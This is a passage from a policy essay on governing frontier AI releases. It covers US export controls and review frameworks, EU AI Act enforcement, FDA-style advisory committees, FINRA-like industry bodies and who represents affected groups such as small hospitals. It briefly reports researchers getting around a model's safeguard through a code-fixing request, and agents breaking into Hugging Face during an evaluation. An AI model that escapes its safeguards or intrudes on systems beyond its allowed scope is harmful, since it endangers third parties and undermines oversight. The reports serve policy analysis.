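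Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, makes a similar complaint about the document in which Anthropic sets out Claude's values. He accepts that its writers are serious and thought hard about it, but argues that this does not give them democratic authority. The same argument applies to board members and advisers, such as a former central banker or a professor of computer science.

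The Trust could improve on this fairly easily. Its trustees elect their own successors, so unless the trust agreement forbids it, they could offer one of the five places to someone chosen by small hospitals. That person would have only one of five votes and could not stop a release, but would receive the Trust's briefings and help choose members of Anthropic's board.

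## Regulators and government review before release

A regulator gets its powers from the law, whereas trustees, directors and invited evaluators mostly get theirs from the company they oversee. A developer therefore can't weaken a regulator by rewriting a policy or ending a contract. Where legislation allows, a regulator can make the developer hand over test results, question its staff, and fine it or stop a release if the answers are unsatisfactory. A regulator that has these powers and judges by a known standard meets all four conditions of accountability.

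Government review before release does not give affected people a voice. Suppose an agency reviews a model that is very good at breaking into computers. The agency's engineers argue with the developer's engineers about test results for three weeks, and then the agency approves the release. The small hospitals that will have to defend themselves may never hear about the review. Hospital staff in the agency's country can vote for the politicians who appoint its head, but nobody has asked them how long they need to install a patch.

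In 2026 the US government gained a good deal of power over AI model releases, but it was not very open about how it used that power and gave affected people no formal role.

### The executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

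Officials also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which precedes any general release. In April, Anthropic chose about 50 partners for Mythos Preview by itself. A developer that followed the new framework would first show the model to the government, and the two would then choose partners jointly.

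The order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". This help could do more for a hospital than a seat on a committee, but the order gives hospitals no part in deciding who gets help first.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* says this ruled out an "FDA for AI", an idea that had circulated in Washington for weeks, although a mandatory system would need the government benchmark. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence alone, because he would need authority from an existing law or a new one passed by Congress.

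### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used existing law to apply export controls to two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a federal ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans lost access to the model too, presumably because Anthropic could not quickly check every user's nationality.

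The shutdown lasted 19 days according to De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, though some accounts say 18. Every customer that had built something on the models learned without warning that a government decision could cut off an important supplier, and there was no published rule for reinstating that supplier.

Export controls suit a government that wants to act fast. Congress exempted decisions under the main export-control statute from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so the government does not have to invite public comment first, and a company has few ways to challenge a decision in court.

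The government then cleared Mythos 5 for selected organisations. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations had approved access to restricted models by early August, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. She thinks this list may be the most consequential part of the process, because small firms, researchers and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place on it.

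OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it released the model at first only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and Sam Altman introduced the news on social media with the words "Bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

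Officially, OpenAI volunteered, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best products, possibly for declining to wait. Nobody outside the government could identify the reason with confidence. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only. Its hostility to the administration is a reason for caution, but Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the same administration, reached the same conclusion in June.

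The restrictions may have been justified. Ball considers the security concerns serious, and the Center for American Progress allows that another administration might have taken similar action on Mythos. Outsiders can't tell whether the restrictions were justified because they don't know what standard the models failed to meet. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks reported by PYMNTS.

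### The secret framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework on 1 August but did not publish it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House showed it to a selected group of technology companies that generally excluded smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to ask for it to be published. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

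Days after Trump signed the order, the administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models. The NSA took a leading role in the new programme, and its deputy director did not say which companies had joined, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

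De Mooy proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it. Few of the answers are public:

| Question | What the public knows |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The NSA director decides, using a classified test |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days under the order, with no public rule on extensions or on what happens when time runs out |
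| Who gets early access? | Developers and officials choose together, by unpublished criteria |
| What can a developer do if it disagrees? | No published appeal, and the order itself creates no right that anyone can enforce in court |
| What will the public hear, and when? | Nothing in the order requires officials to tell it anything |

De Mooy makes a good case that officials can keep tests of hacking ability secret, so that adversaries don't learn from them, and still tell the public how the review works. For decades the United States published the thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while it kept its methods of assessment classified. A company could tell whether the rules applied to it without learning how the government broke codes. Officials could similarly publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the possible outcomes, and yearly figures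 on how many models they reviewed and how long the reviews took.

Developers can design a model to fall just under a published threshold. This is a particular problem when the threshold is based on computing power, because later training can make a model much more dangerous while using little additional computing power. De Mooy would therefore let officials update the threshold and use it only as a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous capabilities.

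Without published rules, outsiders cannot check whether the government treats companies alike. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but if it did, those excluded might not find out. Anthropic, which was already fighting the Defense Department in court, had reason to wonder whether officials objected to more than its safeguards.

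The government was the forum in these cases, and a strong one, because it could get information from developers, question them and stop their releases. The same officials also made release decisions themselves, for which they answered to hardly anyone.

### Should a regulator license models?

On 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5, Dario Amodei published an essay asking for the government to have the power to block models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, with that power from the first day.

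Anthropic published a detailed framework alongside the essay. Developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. Quartz (2026) reports that they would also publish summaries of the results, hire at least one independent evaluator to review them, and face fines that rise with repeated violations. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also promises safeguards against misuse of the power to block releases and suggests that lawmakers could start with something lighter. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, says the main difference is that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release.

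Ball set out the case against the system that had actually emerged in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a post that he stressed did not give OpenAI's views. His objections fall roughly into four groups:

1. Nobody knows the requirements. The administration itself could not say which safeguards would satisfy it, so whenever a company asked to release a model as capable as Mythos, the safe answer for an official was no.
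2. The government lacks the expertise to write good requirements. It hired someone with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI and dismissed him within days. Any standard it did produce in June might be irrelevant by September.
3. Delay is expensive. A developer recovers much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up, and investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that the whole world can buy what comes out of them.
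4. Restriction can make AI less safe. Companies learn how to improve guardrails from large numbers of real users. If only about 100 organisations have the best models, the people who are already powerful, including the government, become more so.

The first two seriously weaken the case for the informal system of June 2026 but are much less of a problem for Amodei's proposal, because a statute could require the agency to publish its standards, hire specialists and decide by a deadline. None of this exists yet, and Congress would reproduce Ball's problem, though with a better legal basis, if it created the power to block releases before the agency had the expertise.

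His point about learning applies to any licensing system, however well designed. It should matter most to small hospitals, which are harmed if attackers get a model and also if only large firms can use it for defence. A regulator could partly answer the objection by approving releases in stages, widening access as the evidence improves. But weights cannot be published in stages, so any learning from real users would come after anyone can get a copy.

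The FAA model also has weaknesses. The agency lacks the staff to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the certification. Boeing employees did some of this work on the 737 MAX, and the FAA approved the aircraft without properly understanding a flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. Congressional investigators partly blamed the FAA's closeness to Boeing. This is an example of capture, in which an oversight body serves those it oversees. Capture can happen without bribes, because an agency that depends on a company's engineers for its knowledge will tend to see problems their way.

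An AI agency would be more vulnerable to capture by the industry it regulates than the FAA is, because a few developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models and pay far more than a government can. The agency would need its own testers, limits on staff moving directly to jobs at developers, and someone involved in its reviews whose interests differ from the developer's.

### Washington after the midterms

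On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", days after the White House accord with six companies. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the task force is to reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as AI companies.

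This is the closest the administration has come to offering affected people a role, but outreach can mean anything from serious consultation to a mailing list, and an intelligence chief has more experience with secrecy than with public hearings. Trump's announcement did not require Clayton to hear these groups before a particular release or to respond to what they said.

In one exit poll from November's congressional elections, more than half of respondents called AI and data centres a major factor in their vote. The Democrats won both houses. The election had consequences for politicians, but voters could hardly judge a framework they had not been allowed to read.

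The FRONTIER Act has attracted the most attention of any bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and introduced the bill on 23 July. It would require developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

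Covering internal use is important because harm can occur before there is a release to review, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. But an emergency power is designed for the worst cases, and it would not help a hospital that only wanted access before its competitors, or a month to fix its software.

The original bill would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers, such as transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline that would preserve stronger state laws. That would protect the existing requirements of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by the end of the month and that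 she may go ahead without him.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposes a three-year ban on new state AI laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, replied that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most. Both points are reasonable, and a strong national law would address them better than a weak one.

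The new Congress meets in January 2027 with 56 Democratic senators and at least 259 Democrats in the House. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill will normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. He thinks narrower measures, such as protection for whistleblowers, have better prospects than a comprehensive law. Congress can also hold hearings without the president's agreement. Committees with subpoena powers could ask for the secret framework, which would greatly improve accountability even if no bill passed.

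### The European Union

The European Union (EU) set out its powers in law before using them. Its 2024 AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

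The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

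The Commission does not approve models before release. A developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, so officials may know of a model while it is still in training. After that, the company decides when to release the model, and the Commission can intervene if it finds a problem. This avoids some of the delay that worries Ball, but the Commission can do little about a model's weights once they are published.

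The scientific panel, one of two bodies that advise the regulator, consists of independent experts without ties to developers. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a formal alert, and the Commission can respond by investigating. This is a useful check on officials who might overlook or ignore a risk. But the experts are selected for their knowledge, and no group of affected people has chosen them.

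Affected people have a better chance of being heard in the advisory forum. The Commission appoints the forum's members from industry, small companies, universities and civil society, and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The forum must meet at least twice a year. It writes opinions when the Commission or the member states' board asks for them, and publishes an annual report.

A patients' organisation with a seat on the forum could argue for better rules but would have little influence over a particular model. Judged against the six conditions for representation, the forum offers little more than a chance to speak. The Commission picks the members, the AI Act gives the forum no right to see a developer's confidential test results, and a body that might meet only twice a year will miss most releases.

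The best evidence on how companies and civil society fare in this system comes from the drafting of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide for developers on complying with the AI Act. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting from September 2024 to July 2025. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part and could comment on three drafts. By the Aarhus standard, this consultation was early and fairly open, and it was far broader than Microsoft AI's consultation on its code of conduct.

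Participants did not all have the same kind of access. Developers had their own workshops with the experts drafting the text. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that civil society was mostly limited to written comments and large online meetings, where participants typed questions and voted on which ones to raise. Developers needed to explain what was technically feasible, and workshops were a sensible place to do that, but they also let developers answer objections and propose wording, which nobody can do through an online poll.

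The text changed in the developers' favour on at least one important point. The third draft listed risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, for developers to consider, and civil society groups objected. The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It asks developers to consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but gives them more discretion over these. Developers did not get everything they wanted. The code still requires outside evaluation, with exceptions, and Meta refused to sign it.

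The code also gives officials more information than the public. Signatories send the AI Office a full report on each model, but they have to publish a summary only if doing so helps assess or reduce systemic risk. Unlike an American hospital, a European one can therefore know the rules, but it may still know very little about how a developer has applied them.

### Audits in Illinois and California

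Illinois's 2026 law on frontier models, SB 315, instead requires yearly outside audits. An auditor can check internal records to see whether a developer kept its promises, which someone who reads only the system card has to take on trust. But the developer may have released half a dozen models by the time the audit takes place.

California has focused on who checks AI models. Its governor has signed AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 began as a proposal for AI auditors to register with the state and to let the public report auditors' misconduct. Senator Jerry McNerney first introduced SB 813 as a plan for the state to approve private organisations that would check models against safety standards. An early version would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits, so people harmed by a model would have had a weaker claim in court in exchange for better inspection.

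Private verification lets a state draw on expertise that it can't afford to employ, but it creates a conflict of interest when developers choose and pay their own verifiers. Banks were in the same position before the 2008 financial crisis, when they paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities and could switch agencies if they disliked the result. Registration helps a little, because a verifier that is too generous can lose its standing, but only if someone notices.

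### The Paris call

National regulators share a weakness because people abroad can't vote for the governments behind them. On 9 November 2026 nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration, also known as the Paris call, that at least addresses this problem. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists France, Britain, Japan, Canada and Sierra Leone among the governments, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies. Canada's version also named four non-profit organisations, including SaferAI, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026).

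The signatories promise to develop a common way of evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and share information about serious incidents. Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and will make sure they can shut down a model under their control, even during training or internal use.

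Under the declaration, developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with "existing practices and arrangements". Some of this wording resembles that of safety frameworks, and a company could argue that it already complies. The declaration is also not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

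The United States and China, the two governments with the most power over releases, had not signed the declaration when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported on it. Google and Meta had not signed either.

The declaration mentions affected people mainly as potential victims. Governments recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. If that led to legislation, a hospital in Kenya attacked with an American model would benefit, but it would still have no say before the model's release. The most useful promise for such a hospital may be the standard format for test results, which would let outsiders compare two models without reconciling two companies' methods.

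### The drug committee as a model

A regulator can seek outside advice before a decision and still make that decision itself, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does. The FDA can convene an advisory committee when it wants advice, for example on whether to approve a new drug.

The agency announces the meeting at least 15 days ahead and normally publishes briefing papers from its staff and the company at least two working days before it. At the meeting, the company presents its evidence and FDA staff give their own analysis. The rules then reserve at least an hour for members of the public who have signed up to speak. Most committee members are doctors, statisticians and other specialists. A drug committee usually also has a voting consumer representative and a non-voting industry representative. Many meetings include a voting patient representative, a practice that grew out of the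 AIDS campaign.

The members vote simultaneously, so that nobody can wait to see how a famous colleague votes. An official reads out each name and vote, and members explain their reasons. The FDA then makes its own decision.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually follows its advisory committees' recommendations, though they are not binding. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross found that it went against 22% of them between 2008 and 2015, usually by being more restrictive. Joseph Daval and colleagues, who counted differently, put the figure at 12% for drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The agency overruled unfavourable votes more often than favourable ones, approving about a third of the drugs that lost a vote and 97% of those that won one.

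The best-known disagreement concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, ten of the advisory committee's eleven voting members said that the main trial did not provide good enough evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021, and three members resigned. The public could see that the agency had overruled its advisers, and the manufacturer, Biogen, discontinued the drug in 2024 after most insurers and doctors had avoided it. The proceedings of OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, are confidential.

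The arrangement has some flaws. Two working days is far too little time for ordinary people to read hundreds of pages. The FDA selects the consumer representative from a list of nominees, and consumers can't remove that person. The company whose drug is under discussion has paid the travel costs of some members of the public who speak. In most cases the FDA also decides whether to call a meeting, and it called far fewer in 2021 than in 2012.

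An AI regulator could fix several of these problems. For a model that can break into computers, small hospitals could elect one voting member of an advisory committee and software maintainers could choose another, through their existing organisations. A developer's representative could attend without a vote. The committee could examine working exploits in a closed session, as FDA committees can do with trade secrets, and discuss in public who should get the model first. If the agency then rejected a committee vote of nine to two, it would have to publish its reasons.

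Thirty days would be just enough, because the Aarhus minimum for comments on an environmental assessment is four weeks and the committee needs only a day or two. The most serious objection is still that a public notice would alert attackers, so for the most dangerous models the regulator might have to announce only the type of capability and hear the rest in private.

Deciding what to ask a committee is the harder part. A drug committee considers one product for one disease, with trial data on people who have it. A committee asked whether the benefits of a general-purpose model exceed its risks would mostly be reporting its members' general feelings. It could give a much better answer to a narrower question, such as whether small hospitals should have the model for a month before everyone else.

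## Sector representatives and industry standards bodies

A sector representative speaks for one group of organizations or workers, such as banks, hospitals, power and water companies, software maintainers or nurses. A regulator might, for example, reserve a committee seat for a representative of small hospitals. Trade associations and unions already supply governments with such representatives, so AI developers would not have to invent the role.

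A developer can involve hospitals in three ways that are easy to confuse. It can give them early access to a model so they can find flaws in their own systems. It can ask a hospital's security chief for advice, for instance on how long a patch takes to install. Or it can give hospitals a say in whether, when and to whom it releases the model.

A hospital with early access may not know when the general release is coming, and an adviser may learn from the news that the developer ignored the advice. A delegate with a say in the decision can at least make the developer answer an objection before it acts. The delegate doesn't need to use the model or know how to build one.

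### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the restricted release of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* (Scorah and Petras, 2026) describes the original group as 12 technology and finance companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and 40 other organisations. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more, from over 15 countries. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that they came from industries with little presence in the first group, such as power, water, telecoms and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

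Anthropic said that for all the partners, "a successful attack on their codebase could be catastrophic". It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

This is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, because repairing one widely used program protects everyone who runs it. But it favours large organisations. No hospital treats anywhere near 100 million people, so a small one would mostly have to rely on its suppliers. If the company that makes its records software gets the model, the hospital eventually gets a patch, but the company has less reason than the hospital to mention that installing the patch will take a month.

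The criterion also concerns the software an organisation runs. Anthropic did not ask whether other water companies would accept a partner as their spokesman, and did not need to, because it was choosing recipients.

There is no public evidence that the partners had a say in the release. Anthropic has not described a vote, a veto or a procedure for objections. The partners' experience may have helped Anthropic design safeguards for a wider release, which would make their role advisory at most.

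One Glasswing partner, Amazon, did have a large effect on a later release, but not through Glasswing. In June its researchers got around a safeguard on Fable 5. According to Anthropic, as reported by the South African technology site TechCentral, they only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Export controls on the model followed, although Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Amazon didn't need to be a Glasswing partner to do this, and a water company probably couldn't have done it even as a partner.

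### Who was missing

Scorah and Petras think Anthropic was right to warn others, and that some of its competitors would simply have released the model. They object that the group Anthropic chose included no unions, civil society organisations or bodies that work to hold AI companies to account. The companies it did choose stand to profit from AI development. Beyond broken software, Scorah and Petras worry about threats to elections, to jobs and to people whose languages AI systems handle badly.

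They acknowledge the counterargument that a cybersecurity problem needed a cybersecurity response. Anthropic wanted people who could repair software flaws before attackers found them, which a union can't do. Each additional organisation with access also increases the risk that someone will misuse the model.

This is a good answer to who should receive the model, but it doesn't settle who should have a say in its release. A nurses' union has no use for exploits, but it could make useful arguments about whether hospitals should get access before banks. Scorah and Petras also blur receiving the model with having a say when they ask for a seat at the table. As far as outsiders know, Apple and Microsoft had no say in the release even though they were on the access list, so adding a union to that list would have given it a hacking tool it didn't need and no influence over Anthropic.

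Their case is stronger for unions than for accountability groups, because union members elect their officers. Scorah and Petras, who co-founded Back Channel, an alliance of accountability groups, describe their field as fragmented and underfunded. They want it to pool its money, agree on a common set of policies and build safer channels for whistleblowers. These changes might well make developers listen, but they would not let nurses or patients dismiss the people who speak for them.

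### A FINRA for AI

Glasswing was one company's programme, and its rules bound nobody else. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body for the whole industry in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation funded by American brokers and supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

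The new body would develop tests for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and run them with federal agencies and national laboratories. It would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as "frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer publishes the weights. Weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt.

At first, developers would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis gives no date for this change and doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger seemed to warrant one.

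The industry would provide most of the money, because good testers and large amounts of computing power are expensive. The essay mentions board seats for independent technical experts and open-source representatives. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis added that independent members, such as winners of the Turing Award, computing's top prize, would form a majority. Industry and government would also have seats.

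None of these people would represent hospitals, banks or workers. Even the independent experts, who don't work for developers, wouldn't answer to a hospital. The open-source members come closest to being sector representatives, though they might represent people who publish AI models more than volunteers who maintain ordinary software. TechCentral points out that African governments would have no voice in a body that decided which models reached their markets.

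The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan almost immediately. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, criticised its voluntary first stage, which he said would produce "only a suggestion, not a standard". He also warned that a process limited to the companies would solve their problems and let governments appear to be acting.

### FINRA's seats and its supervisor

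FINRA's board is more carefully designed than anything yet proposed for AI. In recent years its seats have been as follows:

| FINRA seats | Number | Who fills them | Nearest seats in Hassabis's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 3 | Small firms elect them | None |
| Mid-sized firms | 1 | Mid-sized firms elect them | None |
| Large firms | 3 | Large firms elect them | Industry, number not stated |
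| Particular lines of business, such as investment funds | 3 | The board appoints them | Perhaps open source |
| Public governors | At least 11 | The board appoints them | Independent experts, a majority |
| Chief executive | 1 | The board hires them | Not stated |
| Government | 0 | Nobody | Government, number not stated |

Small firms make up about nine-tenths of FINRA's members, so in a single election they could take every elected seat. Separate elections by firm size prevent this, and also prevent a few large firms from speaking for everyone. An AI body could similarly let small hospitals and large hospital chains elect separate delegates.

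The public governors are less useful as a model. FINRA's rules bar them from having significant business ties to brokers and require them to outnumber the industry's governors, but ordinary investors don't elect them and can't remove them. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) also notes a concern about "composition drift", in which the public members' interests shift over time and the board's priorities shift with them. A retired broker and a consumer advocate might both qualify as public governors, and a board that appoints its own members may prefer the broker.

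The SEC makes up for some of this. A firm that trades securities with the public normally has to join FINRA, so it can't escape the rules by resigning. FINRA must submit its rule changes to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject many of them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules, inspect it and remove its officials for serious failures. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

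An investors' group that FINRA's governors ignored can still object to a new rule before the SEC, which can block it. In 2024 a federal appeals court also held that FINRA probably could not lawfully expel a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies now planned for the body to operate without government oversight. It was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

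The companies had originally wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that in July the White House was considering a plan modelled on FINRA, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The fullest account is *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. It reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it took further action.

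The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, explain how developers should keep their existing safety promises, and accredit auditors. In September its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself or who could join. Stan adds that its enforcement powers were still unknown.

As of early December, the companies do not appear to have launched the Authority or named its board, though the press has reported candidates for senior posts. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, about becoming chief executive, and had contacted Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. 李 also lists Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor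 David Friedberg, but cautions that the planners had not yet contacted some of the people on the list.

The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, a researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. They are well qualified, and the list has some political balance, but it includes nobody from a hospital, a bank or a union. Christiano would also be advising a body that sets standards for OpenAI.

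The signatories of the White House accord include all three companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January. If the Authority opens in early 2027, the companies will have chosen their auditors before it can accredit any.

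There is a good case for common standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in late November, says the company has to make serious safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Pausing work on its most capable models in September put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. A body that told developers what the others were doing would make it easier for them to be cautious. But three companies can solve that problem among themselves and still leave out everyone else their decisions affect.

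### Bodies with balanced seats

Some institutions reserve votes for people on opposite sides of a dispute. The oldest international example is the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency founded in 1919 that writes treaties on working conditions. At its annual conference, each member country has four votes: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The delegates vote separately, so the workers' delegate can vote against their own government. Governments must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative employer and worker organisations, if these exist.

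A treaty needs two-thirds of the votes cast. Governments have half the votes, so they can't pass a treaty alone, but governments and workers together have three-quarters and can outvote the employers. The Governing Body, which runs the organisation between conferences, has the same proportions, with 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers.

Employers can also block a treaty by abstaining, as most of them did in a 2005 vote on a proposed fishing treaty. The vote was 288 to 8 in favour, but abstentions did not count towards the quorum, and the total fell one vote short. Two years later the conference adopted a revised treaty by 437 votes to 2. The delay produced a text that nearly everyone could accept, but few AI developers would wait two years for one. In a longer deadlock, employers and workers argued for more than a decade about whether an ILO treaty protects the right to strike,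 until the Governing Body referred the question to the International Court of Justice in 2023.

German works councils have a quicker procedure. An employer needs the council's agreement on certain matters, including the introduction of software that can monitor staff. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. It has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, whom a court appoints if the sides can't agree on one. The members first vote without the chair. If there is no majority, they discuss the matter again and the chair joins a second vote. The result binds both sides, though a court can review it.

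A group can hold half the seats on a board and still be outvoted. On the supervisory boards of German companies with more than 2,000 employees, employee representatives hold half the seats, but the chair gets a second vote if a tie persists. If the two sides can't agree on a chair, the shareholders' side chooses one.

Suppose a board for AI releases had four seats for developers, four for governments and four for small hospitals, banks, software maintainers and unions. If the vote split six to six, the outcome would depend on the board's default. A tie would block a release if the developer needed a majority to proceed, but allow it if objectors needed a majority to stop it.

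It would make sense to require majority approval before a developer publishes a model's weights, and to put the burden of proof on objectors when the developer can switch the model off. A neutral chair with a two-week deadline would probably be enough to settle disputes about who gets access first.

Neither precedent fits a release board perfectly. The ILO writes general rules and doesn't approve individual products, and a release board would need to act faster than the ILO does. A works council has a list of the employees it represents, whereas a release board's electorate would be much harder to define.

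### Capture

Interest groups can capture a standards body even when its seats are well designed. In 1980 the members of an American fire-safety association were due to vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the piping that protects wires in buildings. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

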